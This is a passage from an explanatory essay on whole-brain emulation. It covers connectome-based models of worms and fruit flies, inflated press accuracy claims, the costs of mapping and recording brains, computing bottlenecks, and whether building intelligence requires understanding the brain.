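Two projects show how far modellers have got. OpenWorm, an open-source effort that began in 2011, has built a simulated body that crawls convincingly when a programmed wave of contractions drives its muscles. It also provides tools for modelling the nervous system at several levels of detail, but these have not reproduced the worm's range of behaviour. BAAIWorm, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues described in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, joins a brain model to a body in a simulated environment, and the virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. Its makers gave the neurons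 realistic shapes and fitted the model to recordings of neural activity. Fitting is a sensible way to fill the gaps in the connectome, but it means the zigzag is not evidence that the wiring was enough.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The strongest evidence for the power of wiring comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a slightly earlier version, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model in three steps:

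1. They made a signed connectome matrix, a table in which the entry for neurons j and i is the number of synapses from j to i, with a plus sign if j excites other neurons and a minus sign if it inhibits them. The sign is not directly visible in the images, so they relied on software that guesses each neuron's chemical transmitter from the appearance of its synapses.
2. They treated every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit and ignored its shape.
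3. They multiplied every entry in the matrix by a single constant, 0.275 millivolts, the effect of one synapse. This was the only number they fitted. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9, which helps to extend the fly's feeding tube, fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

Two equations govern each neuron. With v as its voltage in millivolts, g as the input it is currently receiving, and time t in milliseconds,

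dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

At rest, v is −52. When another neuron fires, g rises or falls after a short delay, depending on the sign, by 0.275 times the number of synapses between the two. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires, v returns to −52, and the neuron cannot respond again for 2.2 milliseconds.

How many synapses have to be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire? The voltage must rise by 7 millivolts, and 7 ÷ 0.275 is about 25.5, which suggests 26. But each synapse adds its 0.275 millivolts to g and not directly to v, and g fades four times faster than v can respond. If g jumps from zero to G, the solution of the two equations is

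v + 52 = (G/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

This peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.157 × G. To reach 7 millivolts, G has to be about 44.4, which takes 162 synapses. A single neuron often makes many synapses onto the same target, so nine neurons with 18 synapses each would be enough. Repeated inputs also add up before they fade, so if the upstream neurons fire steadily at 100 spikes a second, about 50 synapses are enough.

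This is a very crude model of a fly's brain. It leaves out neuropeptides, direct electrical links between neurons, and learning, and its neurons don't fire until somebody stimulates the model. Shiu and colleagues do not trust its absolute firing rates. They used it for questions such as which neurons become active when the fly tastes sugar, and which of those the fly needs to start feeding.

### What the fly model got right

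The researchers first checked whether the wiring mattered. With the real connectome, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones, the stimulation activated MN9 in one simulation out of 100.

They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region would make MN9 fire when activated. To test the predictions, they activated each type with light in living flies and checked whether the feeding tube extended.

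| | Flies extended the tube | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted none | 4 types | 91 types |

Some of the other predictions were more surprising. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons did. Experiments confirmed both points. Activating either group reduced the response to weak sugar, but only the bitter-sensing neurons eliminated the response to strong sugar.

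The team also tested the model on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, which they had not used to choose the constant. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers this grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the neuron strongly, and recordings in flies confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups would. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel out the second group's signal, but the researchers had not yet tested that explanation in flies. A wiring diagram can therefore yield predictions that people would not make from the direct connections alone.

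The model's mistakes are also informative. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the feeding tube but does nothing in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which would have no effect in the model because that neuron is already silent there. The model also failed to predict that another type, Usnea, is important for feeding. When the researchers disabled a neuropeptide-processing gene in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Chemical signals outside the wiring therefore seem to matter in the fly as well as the worm.

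The model was not very sensitive to the fitted constant. Raising or lowering it by 30 per cent, while adjusting the sensory input to compensate, reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to 88 and 85 per cent. The model was more sensitive to assumptions about whether connections excite or inhibit. Glutamate can do either to a fly neuron, depending on the receptor, and an electron microscope does not show which it does at a given synapse. The team assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, the inhibiting effect of bitter tastes vanished, and the rate of false alarms in the experiment with 106 neuron types rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

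### The accuracy figures in the press

Two percentages from this work became widely known in 2026, and both mean less than they appear to. Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of their 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. These were mostly predictions about whether a certain neuron responds to a taste, or whether switching it on or off changes feeding. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, turned this into "91% behavior accuracy" for a virtual fly with a body, although the predictions came from a model without one.

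Futurism reports the other figure, that the model predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the company that Andregg runs, makes the same claim in a post that Human Progress reprinted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The 2024 paper does not give this number, but it almost certainly comes from the experiment in the table above, where the model was right about 101 of 106 types, or 95.3 per cent.

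Most of those types do nothing to the feeding tube, so a model that always answered "no" would have been useless but right about 92 of them, or 87 per cent. A better summary is that the model found ten of the 14 types that do extend the tube and raised one false alarm. On the other 58 predictions its accuracy was 84 per cent. This is remarkable for a model with one fitted number, but unfortunately the inflated versions of the result are better known.

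### Giving the model a body

Andregg is the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering. In March 2026 Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was already public and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body.

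Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) appeared two days after Andregg's announcement and is much more careful. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published 87-joint simulation based on X-ray scans of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, the activity spreads through the connectome, and the program turns the firing of a few chosen neurons into simple commands such as "walk forward" or "turn". The body carries out these commands, which changes what the fly senses.

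The connectome therefore supplies the path from a taste or a touch to a command. When the antennae are dusty, activity reaches the neurons that trigger grooming, and when the fly touches sugar, activity reaches MN9. Controllers in the body model, which developers had already trained to imitate real flies, produce all the leg movements. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that in a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps. Eon did not simulate any of these neurons. The visual system activity that fills much of the screen in the video had little effect on the simulated fly's behavior, and Eon's own account calls it "somewhat 'decorative'".

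Eon's staff also set by hand how strongly each event excites the sensory neurons and how much each command neuron affects the body. They used a handful of the fly's more than one thousand command neurons. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that replacing the connectome with a short script (groom if dusty, feed on sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video.

The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The result walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and the connectome only supplied it with a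 varied enough signal.

Eon says it set its fly's links by hand and used ready-made controllers. If so, the fly is not quite the same case as the sphinx, but the sphinx still shows that lifelike walking is no evidence of a lifelike brain. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network attached to the same body might also produce a walking fly, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's network did any better until the company published the details. The obvious control is to shuffle the connectome and run the virtual fly again. Judging by the shuffled simulations of 2024, the fly would probably stop feeding but could still walk well. Shiu himself accepted that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

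Futurism quotes Wissner-Gross drawing a bolder conclusion, that if a fly brain can close the loop from perception to action, emulating a mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". This does not follow from the demonstration, because the brain model never controlled any of the legs.

### Flies that play Doom

A new connectome removed one of the reasons Eon could give for its model's shortcomings. FlyWire's map covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, so a model based on it lacks the neurons that receive the brain's commands. The MaleCNS connectome, which Google Research and Janelia released in its first full version in September 2026, covers both. According to *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026), MaleCNS contains more than 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections, and software engineers soon used it to play the video games Doom, Super Mario 64 and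 Beat Saber.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), concluded that most of those he could check do not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. One demonstration involved Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. The system had more or less memorised a sequence of movements. Its creator admitted that it had been trained heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

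Other projects attach a flexible program to the connectome and train the program to play, as in the sphinx. Others train the strengths of the connections until the network can do the job. In both cases, Mineault says, "the connectome is beside the point". A fair test would leave the connections alone, feed in realistic sensations, and let activity in the nerve cord move a simulated body with realistic muscles. Mineault regards this as an open research problem, although he thinks the nerve cord could make a great difference to future simulations.

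### Different activity from the same wiring

Even a perfect connectome leaves a lot out. Mineault lists the exact strength of each synapse, how much current it passes, how long it delays a signal, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Differences in any of these can make circuits with the same wiring diagram behave differently. Suppose two neurons excite each other through ten synapses in each direction, and one briefly becomes active. If each synapse passes on 9 per cent of the activity, the signal shrinks by a tenth with each crossing and dies away, falling to 12 per cent of its original strength after 20 crossings. If each passes on 11 per cent, the signal grows by a tenth with each crossing, reaches nearly seven times its original strength after 20, and keeps growing.

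Loops magnify small errors in this way. The path from taste to feeding seems to run mostly in one direction, which may be why changing the constant by 30 per cent did little harm to Shiu's model. But loops are not always a problem. Shiu and colleagues mention a similarly simple model that reproduced the behaviour of the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons around which a patch of activity moves as the fly turns.

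A small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces a steady rhythm that moves part of the stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this group to three model neurons with one basic plan of connections, and simulated more than 20 million versions with different synaptic strengths and neuron properties. Only about 2 per cent produced a rhythm like the animal's. A modeller who knew only which neurons connect to which would therefore be unlikely to reproduce that rhythm.

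The versions that worked had widely different settings. This makes it harder to infer a circuit's settings from recordings alone, but it is encouraging for emulation as a route to AGI, because a copy might think perfectly well without having exactly the settings of the original brain. Its makers would still need a way to find a working combination, and they could not expect to find one by chance in a circuit with billions of neurons.

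Recordings may narrow the search faster than this suggests. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stood for the real brain, and a "student" network with the same wiring had to learn the properties of its neurons and synapses by training. When the student learned only to perform the teacher's task, its internal activity was often quite different from the teacher's. When it also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its remaining neurons tended to match the teacher's too.

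If the result holds in real tissue, researchers can study larger brains, where nobody can record every neuron, by mapping all the wiring, recording some of the neurons and calculating the activity of the rest. But the student network in these experiments started with the teacher's wiring. In the worm, some signals bypass the wiring, so a student with only the connectome would lack some of the routes it needed.

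### Using what a circuit is for

For one part of the fly's brain, knowing the task largely made up for the lack of recordings. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathway. Without using recordings of neurons, they trained the network's unknown properties, such as the strength of each type of connection, until it could detect movement in video. Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* reports that the model predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduces the results of more than two dozen earlier experiments.

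That appears to conflict with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that wiring and a task are often not enough. The most likely explanation is that the visual system is an unusually favourable case. A fly's eye has hundreds of nearly identical units, each with much the same circuit behind it, so the model could use the same settings for every neuron of a given type. According to Shiu and colleagues, this kind of model had 734 free parameters, very few for a network of tens of thousands of neurons. A model of a part of the brain without such repetition would have far more unknowns.

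The method also requires somebody to know what the circuit does. Biologists have known what the motion detection circuit does for decades. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do or how. This partly supports critics who say that brain simulation needs a theory of brain function. Researchers use knowledge of function in place of missing measurements, so the fewer measurements they can make, the more they will depend on that knowledge.

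### Reflexes, moods and memories

So far connectomes have been most useful for finding the neurons behind a short, simple response when biologists already know where it starts and ends. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a connectome-based model that picked out ten types of neuron that might coordinate grooming. Experiments then confirmed a key prediction, that activating one inhibitory type would make flies stop grooming almost at once. John Tuthill, who worked on the sphinx, used a similar approach to find a circuit that seems to control walking. But The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* points out that most published models have made predictions about simple functions that scientists already understood from recordings.

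A fly's response to a drop of sugar depends on its hunger, arousal, mating state and recent experience. Eon acknowledges that its model largely lacks these internal states. They depend heavily on neuromodulators and hormones, which spread beyond individual synapses. The failures over Usnea and in the worm suggest that a better wiring diagram will not supply these states, though measurements of the molecules might. Zanichelli and colleagues report that data combining wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare and usually lack this molecular detail.

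The fly models also cannot form new memories, as Andregg acknowledges, because their connections never change. This omission matters more for a route to AGI than any error about feeding. The models may also lack memories the fly had already formed. If a fly learns to avoid a smell by weakening synapses without losing any, a model that takes its weights from the number of synapses will not contain that memory, however accurate the count.

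## What stands between the fly and the human brain

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion. Volume, which largely determines how long a scan takes, grows even faster than the number of neurons, because larger brains have larger cells with longer branches. A fly's brain takes up 0.04 cubic millimetres, a mouse's about 440 and a human's about 1.2 million. A cubic millimetre of human brain holds about 70,000 neurons, compared with 3.5 million at the density of a fly's brain.

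### Mapping the wiring

The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense synapse-level map is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. Its images fill 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people have fully checked only about 2 per cent of the neurons in the mouse sample, and 104 of roughly 16,000 cells in the first release of the human sample.

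This checking, or proofreading, is necessary because the software that traces neurons through the images sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins parts of different neurons. One false join can give a cell thousands of synapses that belong to its neighbour. Correcting the nearby output fibres of one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. If all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain took that long, proofreading them would cost $28 billion. Most would take less time, because pyramidal cells are among the hardest to trace.

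A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, put the cost of proofreading a whole mouse brain at $7–21 billion and the cost of imaging it at only $200–300 million. As Asimov Press relays the plan, 20 electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, and the whole project might take 17. Zanichelli and colleagues give a figure of "upwards of $1 billion" for the proofreading, so even the size of the main expense is uncertain. The imaging estimate is easier to check. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, 500 cubic millimetres of tissue contain 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels (three-dimensional pixels). Twenty microscopes that each record 200 million voxels a second would need

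5 × 10¹⁷ / (20 × 2 × 10⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

which is about four years.

Maximilian Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay, now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That is $1.43 per neuron, about a seventieth of the recent per-neuron cost for zebrafish larvae. He bases this estimate on three new techniques: expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and an AI proofreader.

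Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that light microscopes can replace expensive electron microscopes. A light microscope cannot distinguish two points less than about 250 nanometres apart, but swelling the tissue to 20 times its original width moves points that were 12.5 nanometres apart to 250 nanometres apart. In one demonstration with 16-fold expansion, a standard light microscope imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 330 years to image a whole mouse brain, and 65 microscopes would take about five years.

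Protein barcodes help software trace neurons. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into neurons. Each neuron makes a random selection of the proteins, which coloured antibodies reveal. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. About 270 mouse neurons would share each one, but they would usually be far enough apart to distinguish by position. Software can therefore match two fragments of the same neuron across a gap. In a test on mouse tissue, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

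PATHFINDER, Google Research's AI proofreader, proposes ways to join the fragments and judges which results are shaped like real neurons. Schons says it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take 6.5 million hours and cost $65 million at $10 an hour. The total of $100 million is therefore not absurd, but it leaves only $35 million for everything else.

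It also assumes that the techniques will work together across a whole brain, which nobody has tried. PATHFINDER achieved its speed on high-quality electron microscope images, not on expanded tissue. The barcode test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and one promising virus, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary by Schons's own team, is less optimistic, putting the budget for a mouse connectome at $1 billion and a human one at $100 billion.

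If costs rose in proportion to volume, mapping a human brain would cost about $270 billion even with the $100 million method. Finishing within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 million petabytes, at least an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, although compression might shrink them by a factor of 128. Still, a human connectome mostly requires money, machines and better automation. Technicians can take as long as they need because preserved tissue does not change while they work.

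### Recording a living brain

Recording is harder because the equipment has to capture a living brain's activity as it happens. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect every spike. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. They mostly use calcium imaging, the fluorescent-protein method used in the experiment on signals in worms. The microscope typically takes between one and 30 images a second, so the images show that a neuron was active but often not when or how many times it fired.

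In mice, researchers have to choose between recording many neurons and recording them quickly:

| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging, head held still | up to 1 million | 2 images a second |
| Calcium imaging, mouse moving freely | about 1,000 | 15–40 images a second |
| Voltage imaging, with a protein that responds to voltage | more than 300 | 400 images a second |
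| Electrodes | hundreds to a few thousand | every spike |

The first method produces two million measurements a second. Measuring all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would produce 14 billion, or 7,000 times as many. Better cameras would not be enough, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can resolve single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes can go deeper but damage the tissue they pass through. During operations on people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record a whole mouse brain, and they expect that completely recording a human brain will never be possible.

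Emulation would then depend on inferring what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, said in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would probably require such inferences. There is some evidence that they are possible. Researchers measured the strength of individual synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. A scan could therefore help fill in a wiring diagram by providing estimates of synapse strength.

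Zanichelli and colleagues plan to start with small animals partly to find such rules for use in mammals. But a rule that works in a fly may fail in a mouse, and the failure would be harder to find without complete recordings. Partial recordings could still help, as they did in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's artificial networks.

### How synapses change

Most models of mouse and human brains, like the fly models, cannot form lasting memories because they leave out the changes that learning depends on, which last for hours or years. Some include short-term plasticity, which lasts from milliseconds to seconds. For example, a synapse that has just released a lot of its chemical transmitter has less available for the next spike.

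A common rule for the longer-lasting changes, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. In a simple version, the change in strength for two spikes t milliseconds apart is

+A × e^(−t/τ) if the sender fires first, and −A × e^(−t/τ) if it fires second.

Suppose A is 1 per cent and τ is 20 milliseconds. If the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, the synapse strengthens by about 0.6 per cent, and if the gap is 40 milliseconds, it strengthens by 0.14 per cent. This rule fits experiments with isolated pairs of spikes, but not the effects of bursts or of how often the neurons fire. More elaborate rules, such as those that model the calcium flowing into the receiving cell, fit these effects better.

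An emulation would need a fairly accurate rule for how synapses change, because errors accumulate and could gradually stop even a good copy of a brain from working. If a model made a synapse 0.1 per cent too strong on each of 1,000 occasions, the synapse would end up 2.7 times as strong as it should be. Strong synapses also make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, which strengthens them further, so a model needs some process that prevents runaway growth.

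Scanning cannot directly reveal the rule by which synapses change, because researchers would need to measure a synapse before and after some activity, and the scan destroys it. Comparing scans of trained and untrained animals would give some clues, but animals' brains differ for other reasons too, and every extra connectome is expensive. Researchers can instead study synapses in living tissue, although the changes unfold over hours or days and depend on chains of chemical reactions that are difficult to follow.

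Finding the rules may be easier than mapping a human brain, because they are probably similar from person to person. Researchers might have to find them only once, and could do much of the work in animals.

Without long-term plasticity, a human emulation might still manage a short conversation, because people keep track of the last few seconds partly through continuing activity in their neurons. But like an LLM with fixed weights, it could not retain what it learned from the conversation, and it would cost far more.

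### Why memory is the computing bottleneck

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates the computing needs of two kinds of brain model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels and adds short-term plasticity. The report's website gives estimates of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a model with ion channels was about a thousand times higher, but they divided each neuron into many more compartments.

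Neither kind of model in the 2025 report includes long-term plasticity, neuromodulators or glia, so a working emulation could need much more computing power than the report estimates. The estimates for a mouse are also inconsistent, with 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s on the website (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations) but about 0.1 in one place in the full report. Different ways of updating the synapses might explain the gap.

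A rough calculation shows why arithmetic is not the main difficulty. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Ten thousand of them could in theory do the arithmetic for a human brain, but it would take 25,000 to hold two petabytes of data. (Schons's estimate for a simple model of a human brain is 20,000 chips.)

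The chips also have to read those data. A standard simulation updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second. If it reads the full two petabytes each time, running at the speed of a real brain requires

2 × 10¹⁵ × 10,000 = 2 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second.

Each H100 can read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, so 25,000 of them can read about 8.4 × 10¹⁶. The chips could finish the arithmetic for each simulated second in less than half a second. Limited by memory reads, however, the simulation would run about 240 times slower than a brain, and an AGI running at that speed would need eight months to do a day's thinking.

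Most synapses are idle at any moment, so a program can save computation by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons in the human cortex often average only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, so each synapse could need only a handful of updates a second instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude.

But the program still has to deliver the spikes. If 86 billion neurons each have 5,000 synapses and fire once a second, it has to make 4.3 × 10¹⁴ deliveries a second. Many of these go to synapses stored on other chips, and the connections between chips are much slower than the chips themselves. The savings also shrink when many neurons fire at once.

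Hardware trends have made this imbalance worse. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, those rates multiply processing speed by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and connection speed by 29.

None of this rules out a human-scale simulation. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and the Allen Institute thinks a human emulation would need about an entire data centre. AI companies build data centres with far more chips than the calculation above requires. According to the short summary of the 2025 report, the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

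### Large simulations with too little data

Several projects have built large brain models without waiting for the data. Henry Markram, who started the Blue Brain Project in 2005, said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had a similar ambition and a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

In July 2014, neuroscientists criticised the project's narrow approach and its management in an open letter to the European Commission, and threatened a boycott. The letter eventually gathered more than 800 signatures. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism, and the project changed its leadership and moved towards brain atlases, databases and computing services for researchers. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain. This is good evidence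 against Markram's timetable, but weaker evidence against emulation, because the project never had a human connectome to work from.

Blue Brain produced a detailed model of part of a young rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The researchers placed 60 types of neuron at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the number of synapses was realistic. They filled gaps in the data with measurements from mice, adult rats and other regions of the cortex. The model reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments, so a model built from scattered measurements can produce activity like that of real tissue. But its wiring was only one of many arrangements that fit the statistics, and a different one might have matched the same experiments.

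A smaller model of mouse visual cortex illustrates the risk. Its makers adjusted its connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates, and other experiments later confirmed some of its predictions. But the model did not reproduce another measurement, the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex, until researchers changed the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas.

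Fudan University's model of the human brain has by far the most neurons. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips and simulated about five minutes of activity, at between 1/65 and about 1/120 of the speed of a real brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. The chips had about 224 terabytes of memory in total, perhaps a tenth of what simulating a full human brain would need. That may be why the model has only about 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

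The model's wiring was based on MRI scans that divided one researcher's brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing almost two million neurons on average, and estimated how strongly the cubes were connected. The team then adjusted the model until its activity resembled the blood-flow signals in the researcher's brain scans, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. This is a weak test of the wiring, because the team had fitted the model to signals of this kind and each signal is an average over a huge number of neurons. The project showed that a computer can run 86 billion simple neurons, but it did not show that those neurons work together as they do in a person.

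In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took around 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Each neuron had a branching shape and its own electrical compartments, so the model was far more detailed than Fudan's, though it had only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons. But the cortex contains only about an eighth of a mouse's neurons, and the team had to estimate the wiring from databases because no mouse connectome exists. The simulation showed that this much biological detail is now computationally feasible at this scale, but it did not show that the model could see, remember or control a body as a mouse does.

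The number of neurons in a model is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to an emulation. An earlier Japanese simulation of the human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, had 68 billion neurons, nearly four-fifths as many as a whole human brain. Its makers tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The fly model of 2024 had about half a million times fewer neurons, but because it used measured wiring, it made dozens of successful predictions about particular cells. Even among living brains, neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person.

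## Whether building intelligence requires understanding the brain

Even the largest brain models do not think, and nobody can explain how a real brain does. Some critics conclude from this that nobody can build a mind of any kind. Peter Kassan, a computer scientist, wrote in *Skeptic* magazine in the mid-2000s that neuroscience had no unifying theory. "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it," he wrote.

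The inference rests on the unstated premise that people can build a machine that does what a natural system does only if they first understand how that system does it. Without that premise, ignorance of the brain is clearly a problem only for people who want to copy it. A single counterexample would refute the premise as a general rule, though a critic could still argue that intelligence is a special case.

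### Birds and the theory of lift

Flight is the usual counterexample. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, when nobody could explain in detail how a flapping wing keeps a bird in the air. Aircraft designers avoided the problem by using a fixed wing for lift and a propeller for thrust, two jobs that a bird's wing does at once. In a blog post, the software company Galois makes the same point about cars, whose inventors presumably did not study the physiology of horses. The Wrights did borrow from birds, however. Wilbur wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers' gliders had wings that twisted.

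A critic can reply that the Wrights had a theory of lift, whereas intelligence has no agreed counterpart. What they had was a formula:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet, V the airspeed in miles per hour, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant. The brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than the formula predicted. They worked out that k was about 0.0033, not the traditional 0.005, and measured C for many small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. In the same decade, Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski explained mathematically why a wing produces lift, but the Wrights did not use their explanation.

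So the "theory" that mattered was a rule that fitted measurements. AI developers have a similar rule, a power law that relates a model's loss to the computation used in training. But the Wrights also knew how much lift they needed. Their 1903 aircraft weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles an hour, the formula gives a lift of about 1,515 × C pounds, where C is the lift coefficient, so C had to be about 0.5. Nobody can make the equivalent calculation for AGI, because nobody knows what loss would be low enough, or whether any level of loss would be sufficient.

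The critic is therefore right that the two cases differ, but the difference mostly affects how well anyone can predict success. An engineer who didn't know the weight of an aircraft could still build one that flew, but she couldn't have predicted when she would succeed.

### Building by trial and error

Evolution is a better counterexample because it produced intelligence itself without any understanding of the brain. Random mutations changed animals' brains, and the changes that helped animals reproduce became more common.

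In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. A computer generated random configurations of a reprogrammable chip, kept the ones that did best, and varied them over thousands of generations. The final circuit worked, but Thompson could not fully explain how. It needed some parts that had no wired connection to the output. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses this example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* to suggest that brains probably also do some useful things in ways that people will never understand.

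Trial and error can take a great many attempts. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and a huge number of animals, and Thompson's circuit only had to distinguish two tones. Understanding is valuable largely because it reduces the number of attempts. So the premise might be true in a weaker form, in which building a mind without understanding is possible but would take too many attempts to be practical. The state of neuroscience does not settle whether that is the case.

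Training a neural network is a much more efficient kind of trial and error, because calculus shows which way to change each weight. Kassan thought it could not work for anything complicated. He wrote that a network's behaviour comes from connections too tangled to trace, so a network that does the wrong thing cannot be fixed. He also discussed two sentences in which a committee denies a group a parade permit, one because "they" feared violence and the other because "they" advocated it. He argued that a program would need a store of knowledge about committees and marches to decide who "they" are.

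Kassan was right that the tangle is hard to trace, and probably right that the sentences require knowledge of the world. But LLMs now routinely handle sentences like these without anyone having written down that knowledge for them, and developers correct a network's mistakes by training it further. The networks he had in mind typically had no more than 64 inputs.

Building a complex ability does not always require understanding it, since engineers have trained networks to translate and program without a theory of either. This does not show that someone can build a whole mind without understanding one, because researchers disagree about whether any network has general intelligence. A critic can still argue that the abilities LLMs lack are exactly the ones that need a theory, but this is only a guess unless the critic explains why an ability such as continual learning should need a theory when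 translation and programming did not.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

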